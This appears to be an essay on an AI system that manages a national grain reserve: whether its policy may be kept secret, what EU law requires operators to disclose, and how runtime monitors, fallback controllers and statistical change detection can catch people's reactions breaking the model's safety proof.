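Suppose a tax office audits one taxpayer in five, and anyone it catches hiding $1,000 of tax must repay it and pay a $4,000 fine. Cheating then gains $1,000 four times in five and loses $4,000 once in five, so on average it gains nothing. Hiding the audit rate could make cheating more common, because people who guessed that the rate was 10 per cent would expect to profit even if it was really 25 per cent.

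The IRS has used random audits alongside its hidden formula. *The audit lottery, or preparing for the TCMP audit* describes a programme that picked returns at random and examined them thoroughly. The IRS then used the results to update the formula.

Randomising can also protect a trader. Goodfriend describes a model in which a dealer with private information sets the price of a security. If the dealer can commit to adding random noise to the price, it is generally best to do so, because others then cannot infer the information from the price.

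The grain AI could similarly announce that it will sell 0, 1 or 2 units each week with equal probability. Speculators would know the odds but could not time their trades to the sales. But a trader deciding how much to store for the year cares mainly about the AI's average sales, which the announcement reveals, so randomising would do little to stop traders from cutting their stocks.

### When does hiding a policy help?

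In 1975 David Merrill, a law student, asked the Fed for its instructions and minutes, and then sued for them. The Fed had to defend its secrecy in detail. The Supreme Court allowed a slight delay in publication if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary functions or commercial interests. In 1981 a lower court ruled for the Fed, because the judge did not feel qualified to choose between rival economic theories.

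One of the Fed's arguments resembled the case for keeping an AI's policy secret. Charles Partee, a Fed governor, said that all of the Fed's experience came from acting in secret, so disclosure would make markets' reactions harder to predict. Goodfriend replied that investors' guesses about policy were probably already right on average, so disclosure would mostly remove their errors and make their reactions more predictable. This is a good reply for investors who study the Fed every day, but it does not apply to grain traders who have never heard of the grain reserve, because learning about it would change their behaviour sharply.

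The Fed's staff also estimated that disclosure could add nearly $300 million a year to the government's borrowing costs by making interest rates less steady. Goodfriend thought secrecy was more likely to raise those costs, since investors who have to guess the policy take a greater risk when they buy bonds. But he accepted that hiding very short-term trades could save the Fed money. He also accepted that secrecy might shield the Fed from political pressure, although secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether it has that effect.

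Svensson (2022), in *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency*, says that Goodfriend completely demolished the Fed's case for secrecy, though the Fed took many years to become more open. This slightly overstates what Goodfriend showed, since he himself called the theoretical arguments inconclusive.

Cukierman and Meltzer's *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (1986) presents the best-known model in which a policymaker prefers obscurity. The central bank in the model wants low inflation but also likes surprise inflation, which briefly raises output. How much it likes surprises changes over time, and only the bank knows its current preference. The public tries to infer this preference from the growth of the money supply.

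The bank can blur this evidence by choosing procedures that control the money supply imprecisely. Suppose the resulting noise has three times the variance of real changes in the bank's target. If money grows one point faster than expected, people should then attribute only a quarter of a point to a change in the target. They notice a new policy more slowly, so the bank can surprise them for longer. A bank that cares enough about the near future will choose some noise even if perfect control is possible.

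Goodfriend points out that the bank gains from noise only if it values surprises, its preferences change but persist for a while, and the public cannot observe them. He doubts these conditions fit a bank acting for society, whose goals the public should know. Levine and Pearlman, in *Credibility, Ambiguity and Asymmetric Information with Wage/Price Stickiness*, still find a role for ambiguity when wages adjust slowly. But in a model by Spanjers, unpredictable policy makes a pessimistic public expect too much inflation, and national income falls below its natural level.

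A secret grain reserve also depends on surprising traders. If buying and storing grain costs them $220 a tonne and the AI unexpectedly releases enough to hold the price at $210, they lose $10 on every tonne. The country gets private stocks because traders made a mistake the government could have corrected.

### Policies that work because people know them

Deposit insurance would be almost useless if it were kept secret. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) show why in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank invests the money in projects that double it if left alone but return only the original sum if stopped early. The bank promises $125 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw early, the bank pays them $2,500, and the remaining $7,500 grows to $15,000. The other 80 people get $187.50 each.

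If everyone tries to withdraw early, the bank runs out of money after paying 80 people. A depositor who expects a run therefore does best to join it, even if the bank is sound. But if the government credibly guarantees the deposits, patient depositors do better by waiting, whatever the others do, so there is no run and the government never has to pay. If the government kept the guarantee secret, depositors would still run, and it would owe $2,500 to the last 20 in the queue.

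Bankers may also react to the guarantee. Diamond and Dybvig's basic model has no risky loans, but they note that insured banks may take more risk if outsiders cannot see what they are doing, so insurance would probably need to come with regulation. They also warn that doubts about whether a lender will rescue failing banks can start a run. A government that keeps its rescue policy vague to discourage risk-taking could therefore cause one. Diamond and Dybvig prefer a binding commitment to depositors that still lets the government punish a failed bank's owners and managers.

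The grain reserve has both kinds of effect. Traders who know about it store less, but households that know about it have less reason to hoard flour when they hear of a bad harvest. A designer who hides the reserve to keep traders storing grain also loses the reduction in hoarding.

### Is it right to govern by a hidden rule?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test by which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if making its principle public would defeat its purpose. He reasoned that if a plan must stay secret to succeed, everyone would resist it if they knew of it, because it threatens them with injustice. The secret grain reserve fails this test because it depends on traders not knowing that they are likely to store grain at a loss.

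A strict reading of the test also seems to forbid unannounced restaurant inspections and hidden audit formulas, which most people accept. The best reply is to apply the test to the practice as a whole. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a policy may be secret if the decision to keep it secret is public. Congress openly allowed the IRS to hide its formula, and the formula still works although taxpayers know that it exists. A grain reserve cannot meet this condition so easily, because traders would start storing less once the government announced that it might be holding a secret reserve.

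John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People choosing their society's basic principles must assume that everyone will know them and know that everyone else does. Citizens can then see the justification for the institutions that shape their lives. A defender of secret policies can reply that Rawls was writing about basic principles, and that a rule for selling grain is only an administrative detail. This reply is fair for the timing of a sale, but less convincing for the existence of a national food reserve, which voters might reasonably want to debate.

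Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, went much further. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he argued that an act can be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, because secrecy can change its consequences. This doctrine, called *esoteric morality*, implies that a few people might rightly follow rules they should not teach to others. Sidgwick added that the doctrine itself should probably be kept fairly secret. On this view, a hidden reserve would be right if it prevented enough hunger to outweigh the traders' losses and the risk of exposure.

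A critic can accept Sidgwick's standard and still doubt that officials can apply it. The people who estimate the harm from exposure are the ones who want to keep the secret, and nobody outside can correct them. If the secret gets out, traders may also distrust the government's later statements about food, including true ones.

Bernard Williams objected to the relationship that such secrecy creates, in which a small group understands the real reasons for the rules and manages everyone else. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he called the view "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). The strongest reply to Williams is that colonial government was wrong because it exploited people and rested on false beliefs about who was fit to rule,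 and a secret that benefited everyone would do neither.

That reply is reasonable for a rare emergency. A permanent secret policy run by an AI is harder to defend, because the people it governs could not point out when the officials had misjudged their interests. It also conflicts with Dalrymple and colleagues' hope that society will deliberate about acceptable risks, since people cannot properly weigh the risks of a policy they do not know exists.

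### What must operators disclose by law?

The European Union's AI Act makes some secrecy illegal. In July 2026 the EU amended it and postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. According to EUR-Lex, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
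| An organisation that uses certain high-risk systems must explain a decision to a person it seriously affects | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| An organisation that uses such systems to make or assist decisions about people must inform them | 2 December 2027 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty on chatbots applies whatever the system's level of risk. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and of the decision's main elements. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the amendment postponed the rules that define which of these systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

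From then on, users of these systems must also cooperate with regulators, and public authorities must make sure their systems are registered in an EU database, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The notice to the people affected should state the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, according to the recital Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Law enforcement has separate rules. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

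None of these duties requires an organisation to publish its whole decision rule, although people might reconstruct much of it by comparing enough explanations. The duties about individual decisions probably would not apply to the grain AI, because it buys and sells grain, but they probably would apply to an AI that decided which households received food vouchers.

American law lets the IRS keep more of its AI use secret. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. The IRS did not have to report 65 of them publicly, because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects.

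### Could outsiders verify a secret policy?

The GAO's work shows that auditors can examine a policy without publishing it. In *IRS Return Selection*, the GAO reviewed how one IRS division picks returns for audit and found unclear objectives and inconsistent documentation. According to FedScoop, the GAO later found that the IRS had not fully documented the variables in the AI models that select a sample of returns for audit.

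Auditors have to know what to ask for, but the GAO found in its 2026 report that several AI tools meant to help build criminal cases were missing even from the IRS's internal list. The public also has to trust the auditors, and each additional auditor increases the risk that the policy will leak.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red. The friend hides both balls, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

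The grain AI's operators could first publish a *cryptographic commitment*, a string of characters that fixes the rule without revealing it. They could then prove in zero knowledge that the committed rule meets the safety specification in the world model. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022), by Ning Luo and colleagues, presents a method for proving safety properties of secret programs. The operators could also prove that each trade followed the committed rule, as Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017).

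A tax authority could use these proofs to show, for instance, that its hidden formula ignores religion, while revealing almost nothing that would help taxpayers avoid an audit.

Such proofs would not work for the secret reserve, because traders could learn its size from the proven statement. Suppose the government publishes a world model in which traders hold 20 units, together with a proof that a hidden policy keeps the risk of shortage at 1 per cent. Traders know that this level of risk requires a total of 50 units, so they can work out that the government holds at least 30. They would then cut their own stocks, making the published model false.

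## How could operators notice that people's reactions have broken the model?

Whatever precautions a government takes, people may still react in ways that its world model does not allow. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend checking, while the AI is running, for signs that the model is inaccurate. Operators can do this with a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares what they observe with what the model allows. Even a system with a safety proof needs one, because the proof holds only if people behave in ways the model allows.

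### A monitor, a fallback and an expiry date

Engineers often pair a monitor with a backup in what they call the *simplex architecture*. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe its parts. An advanced controller, such as an AI, normally does the work. A much simpler controller, which engineers can verify, stands by. For the grain reserve, each week might go like this:

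1. The AI proposes purchases and sales.
2. The monitor compares the latest data with the assumptions behind the safety proof.
3. If the assumptions hold and the proposal is within the safety limits, it goes ahead.
4. If the proposal breaks a limit, the software blocks or reduces it.
5. If an assumption has failed, a simple rule takes over, such as "buy grain until the reserve holds 50 units, and sell only in an emergency".

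The backup can be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that operators can't always turn an AI off. A moving car needs a controller, so a backup has to bring the car to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier, since the model has to stay true only until the approval expires.

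### Waiting for shortages takes too long

Operators could simply watch for harm. In the grain-reserve example, the government approved a 1 per cent yearly risk of shortage, and the traders' reaction raised it to 4 per cent. A shortage is four times as likely in a given year if the risk is 4 per cent, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of 4 per cent by 4. Each year without a shortage multiplies them by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. Statisticians add up the logarithms of these factors. If the risk really is 4 per cent, the average gain per year is

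0.04 ln 4 + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.99) = 0.0259.

Collecting evidence of 20 to 1 takes about 116 years on average, because the total must reach ln 20, or about 3. Two shortages multiply the odds by only 16, so the country would have to go through at least three.

Operators can generally estimate how many observations they need by dividing the evidence required by the information each observation provides. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses this method to work out how fast a detector can notice that a language model has started making things up. In that setting, each token (a word or part of a word) provides about 3.5 units of information, more than a hundred times as much as a year of counting shortages.

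A more sensitive alarm is faster but still waits for people to go hungry.

| When the alarm sounds | Average wait if the risk is 4% | Average time to a false alarm if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| After any shortage | 25 years | 100 years |
| After two shortages within ten years | 100 years | 1,150 years |

Measuring the traders' stocks is far quicker than counting shortages. The model assumes that the traders hold 20 units, but they now hold 10. If a survey's typical error is 2 units, this difference is five times as large. In the units used above, one survey provides 10²/(2 × 2²), or 12.5, about 480 times as much information as a year of counting shortages, so one survey would be enough. Even with a typical error of 10 units, six surveys would usually be enough.

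Monitors should therefore directly test the proof's assumptions about people's behaviour. ARIA's original programme thesis similarly proposed monitoring the claims about the environment that a safety proof relies on. Zou (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A car that engineers validated for good visibility has to detect when visibility gets worse and work out what that means for safety.

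Zheng and colleagues add that a monitor can detect a broken assumption only if the relevant information reaches it. Suppose the monitor sees only grain prices, which look the same in ordinary years whether traders hold 20 units or 10. A public reserve of 30 is large enough in one case and too small in the other. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that in such cases

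α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the chance that the monitor approves something unsafe, and β is the chance that it fails to approve something safe. δ measures how much the monitor's data differ between the two situations, from 0 if the data are identical to 1 if they always reveal which situation it is. If δ is 0 and the monitor lets the AI run 95 per cent of the time when that is safe, it will also let the AI run at least 95 per cent of the time when that is unsafe. Someone then has to inspect the warehouses, because better software can't separate two situations that produce the same data.

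### Changes in averages and changes in reactions

Economists look for *structural breaks*, which are dates when a statistical relation changed. The Chow test fits the relation separately to the data before and after a suspected date. If the two fits have much smaller errors than a single fit to all the data, the relation probably changed.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes methods for detecting changes in data that keep arriving. One of them, CuSum, keeps a running score. An observation raises the score if it fits a changed model better than the old one and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero. CuSum signals a change when the score passes a threshold, so small deviations can add up even if none of them would look odd by itself. But in one of the paper's examples, where the average shifts by a tenth of the data's standard deviation, a method that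 is optimal under the paper's assumptions needs about 500 observations to detect the shift, or more than 40 years of monthly data.

Some large changes are also hard to detect. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, found that shifts in averages are easy to detect but changes in how variables react to one another are not. Hendry simulated an economy with two variables, each of which depended on the previous values of both. Halfway through 120 observations, three of the four coefficients changed sign, while the averages stayed the same. Tests for a break detected the change less than 25 per cent of the time, and policy advice based on a model fitted to the whole period would have been misleading.

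Hendry concluded that when economic forecasts fail badly, the usual cause is a shift in averages, not the changed reactions that Lucas described. But a change in reactions can still break a safety proof, even while the forecasts look good.

Operators can easily see the traders' average stock fall from 20 units to 10, but a change in how traders respond to prices can be harder to detect. Suppose traders used to sell an extra 0.1 units a month for every dollar the price rose above normal, and have stopped because they expect the AI to release grain instead. Other influences typically move their monthly sales by 1 unit. The price is usually within $2 of normal, so the change affects sales by only about 0.2 units a month, and operators would need about 12 years of data to get 20-to-1 evidence that it has happened. In a drought that raises the price by $20, they would need only about two months,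 but by then the country would already need the grain.

Operators can learn more in ordinary times by looking at times when the AI's rule changed. In 1983 Robert Engle, Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the term *super exogeneity*. A policy variable, such as the AI's weekly sales, is super exogenous for a relation if the relation stays the same when the rule that sets the variable changes. To test this, economists find the dates when the rule changed and check whether the relation changed too. For example, if the AI adopts a new selling rule in March and traders still respond to its sales as they did before, the new rule has not changed the relation.

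This tests the Lucas critique directly, but only after the AI's rule has changed. It may also miss a change in how traders react, for the reason Hendry gives.

### Did the AI cause the change?

When a monitor finds a change, operators need to know what caused it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes changes that a model causes from changes that come from outside, such as an ageing population in a hospital's area. If a crop disease has reduced the traders' stocks, operators can refit the model and carry on, but if the AI's policy reduced them, a new policy based on the refitted model may make the traders react again.

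A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is working well. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict which patients will die. If doctors stop life-saving treatment because of a prediction, the patient's death makes the model look accurate. Other models predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If a prediction prompts a follow-up visit that prevents the return, the model looks wrong even though it helped the patient.

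*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) notes that steady accuracy does not rule out a change in the underlying relation, and uses a more direct test on fraud data. A program learns to tell whether a record comes from before or after a certain date, first without data on whether the record was fraudulent and then with it. If the added data helps the program date the records, the relation between the records and fraud has probably changed, but in this case it did not help. Monitoring only a model's inputs isn't enough either. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that a model can become less accurate while its inputs look the same as before.

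*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to test whether the model itself caused a change, which none of the checks above can show. For some cases, operators replace the model's predictions with a fixed pattern of labels and swap the labels at regular intervals. If the data then shift in step with the labels, the predictions are probably causing the shift, because outside events would not follow the same timetable. In tests on artificial and partly artificial data, the method raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 per cent of cases where predictions had no effect. It often missed weak effects if the labels changed too quickly.

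The grain AI could similarly alternate between two selling rules and check whether traders' stocks change with the rule. But each simulation used 100,000 observations, and an AI that sells grain once a week makes only 52 decisions a year. Traders might also work out the pattern and respond to the average of the two rules, and operators would then learn nothing from the alternation.

### People who know about the monitor

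Traders may hide a change until they can profit from it. For example, a trader who has sold grain that the model relies on could borrow some for the day of an inspection. Normally, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the time a detector takes to notice a change. But *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that someone who knows the permitted rate of false alarms can choose a change so slight that making them ten times rarer makes the delay about ten times as long.

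A smaller change in people's reactions can do more total harm than a larger one because it takes longer to detect. By the classical formula, halving a small shift in an average makes it take four times as long to detect. If the harm each month is proportional to the shift, halving the shift doubles the total harm done before the alarm.

People can also behave unexpectedly without deceiving anyone. Traders may sincerely expect to sell their grain in a drought, then hold on to it because the price keeps rising. Inspecting their warehouses beforehand would not reveal this. The government could instead pay them to sign contracts promising to sell at an agreed price in an emergency, so that the proof relied less on their intentions.

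Traders can also learn and exploit the rules of the monitor and the fallback. Suppose the public reserve is 45 units, traders hold 5, and the fallback takes over and buys 5 more units for the reserve if a survey finds traders holding fewer than 4. A few traders could hide 1.5 units from the survey, wait for the government's purchases to push up the price, and then sell the hidden units. Some traders tried to profit from the portfolio insurers' known rules in 1987 in much the same way. Buying slowly or from abroad would make the trick less profitable, and the verifier should assume that traders know what triggers the fallback.

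### Harm that comes before the fallback can act

A backup controller can keep a system safe only if it takes over in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A common way to switch in time is to calculate how far the system could move before the next check, and switch while it is still at least that far from the edge of the recoverable states.

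Suppose a country needs 50 units of grain, and traders hold most of its stock. They can cut their holdings by at most 3 units a month. Surveys are monthly. Emergency imports take two months to arrive but can then match any further cuts. Traders could remove up to 9 units between one survey and the arrival of the first imports, so the fallback has to take over before the total falls below 59. With a survey every three months, the threshold would be 65.

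Engineers can calculate this margin for an aircraft from physics. Physical limits partly determine how fast traders can sell grain, since it takes time to move, but depositors can empty a bank within hours. Other losses happen slowly but are hard to reverse. If grain merchants close because the public reserve has taken their business, the fallback can buy grain, but it can't quickly replace the merchants' warehouses and experience.

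### Is the fallback still safe once people rely on the AI?

When the fallback policy φ takes over, people are still behaving as they learned to under the AI's policy π, so φ must be safe under that behavior, R(π). People then adjust to φ, so it must also be safe under R(φ) and whatever they do in between. Tests from before the AI arrived don't show whether φ is safe under any of these behaviors.

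Suppose the fallback is to close the public reserve and leave storage to private traders. These traders held 20 units before the AI, but they now hold 5 and may have given up the storage space for the other 15. The risk of shortage would then be higher than before the AI.

A fallback that keeps 50 units in the public reserve is much better, because it doesn't depend on private stocks. But it could still break the safety limit if farmers had come to rely on the AI and planted less.

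Operators can deal with part of this problem by checking the fallback repeatedly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. For the grain reserve, the verifier could use the latest figures for stocks, planting and warehouse space to check, before each of the AI's decisions, whether the fallback would still work afterwards, and block the decision if it would not. This would catch a slow decline in private storage if somebody measured it.

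Operators could also run the fallback for a few weeks each year. Staff would stay in practice, and modellers would see how people respond to it. However, people who knew the dates might prepare, so a successful drill would not prove that an unexpected switch would go well.

The institutions around the AI can also lose skills or influence. Ammann leaves open whether institutions can adopt this technology without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions broadly aligned with the people's interests. A legislature that has not debated food policy for ten years may struggle to take it over when the monitor raises an alarm.

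### What should operators record, test and publish?

For every assumption about behaviour in the proof, operators should name a measurement that could show it to be false. For the grain reserve, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Measurement | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Traders hold at least 3 units | Inspections of randomly chosen warehouses | Monthly |
| Traders sell more when the price rises | Traders' response to small planned changes in the AI's sales | Every three months |
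| Farmers plant as much as before | Satellite images of fields | Every season |
| Emergency imports arrive within two months | A trial order | Yearly |

Testing many assumptions produces more false alarms. If operators test 20 assumptions, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Lowering the chance for each test to 0.25 per cent reduces the overall chance to about 5 per cent but makes real changes harder to detect. It makes sense to set the most sensitive alarms for changes that would do the most harm or be hardest to reverse.

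Operators should log each version of the AI's policy, when it took effect, and when the public learned of it. They need those dates to test whether a change in traders' behaviour followed a change in policy. They should also record the model's forecasts before the results come in, so that nobody can quietly adjust them afterwards.

The operators should publish the assumptions, the survey results, the fallback rule and every alarm, including false ones. Outsiders may know about a reaction that the modellers missed. The operators should keep the times and places of inspections secret, because a trader who knows them can prepare.

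Publishing results also affects behaviour. If traders learn that private stocks have fallen, they may expect higher prices and store more grain, which helps rebuild the stocks. But if a bank's monitor detected that depositors were starting to leave, publishing the alarm at once could start a run. Operators should decide in advance how quickly to publish each kind of alarm, and include people's reactions to its publication in the model.
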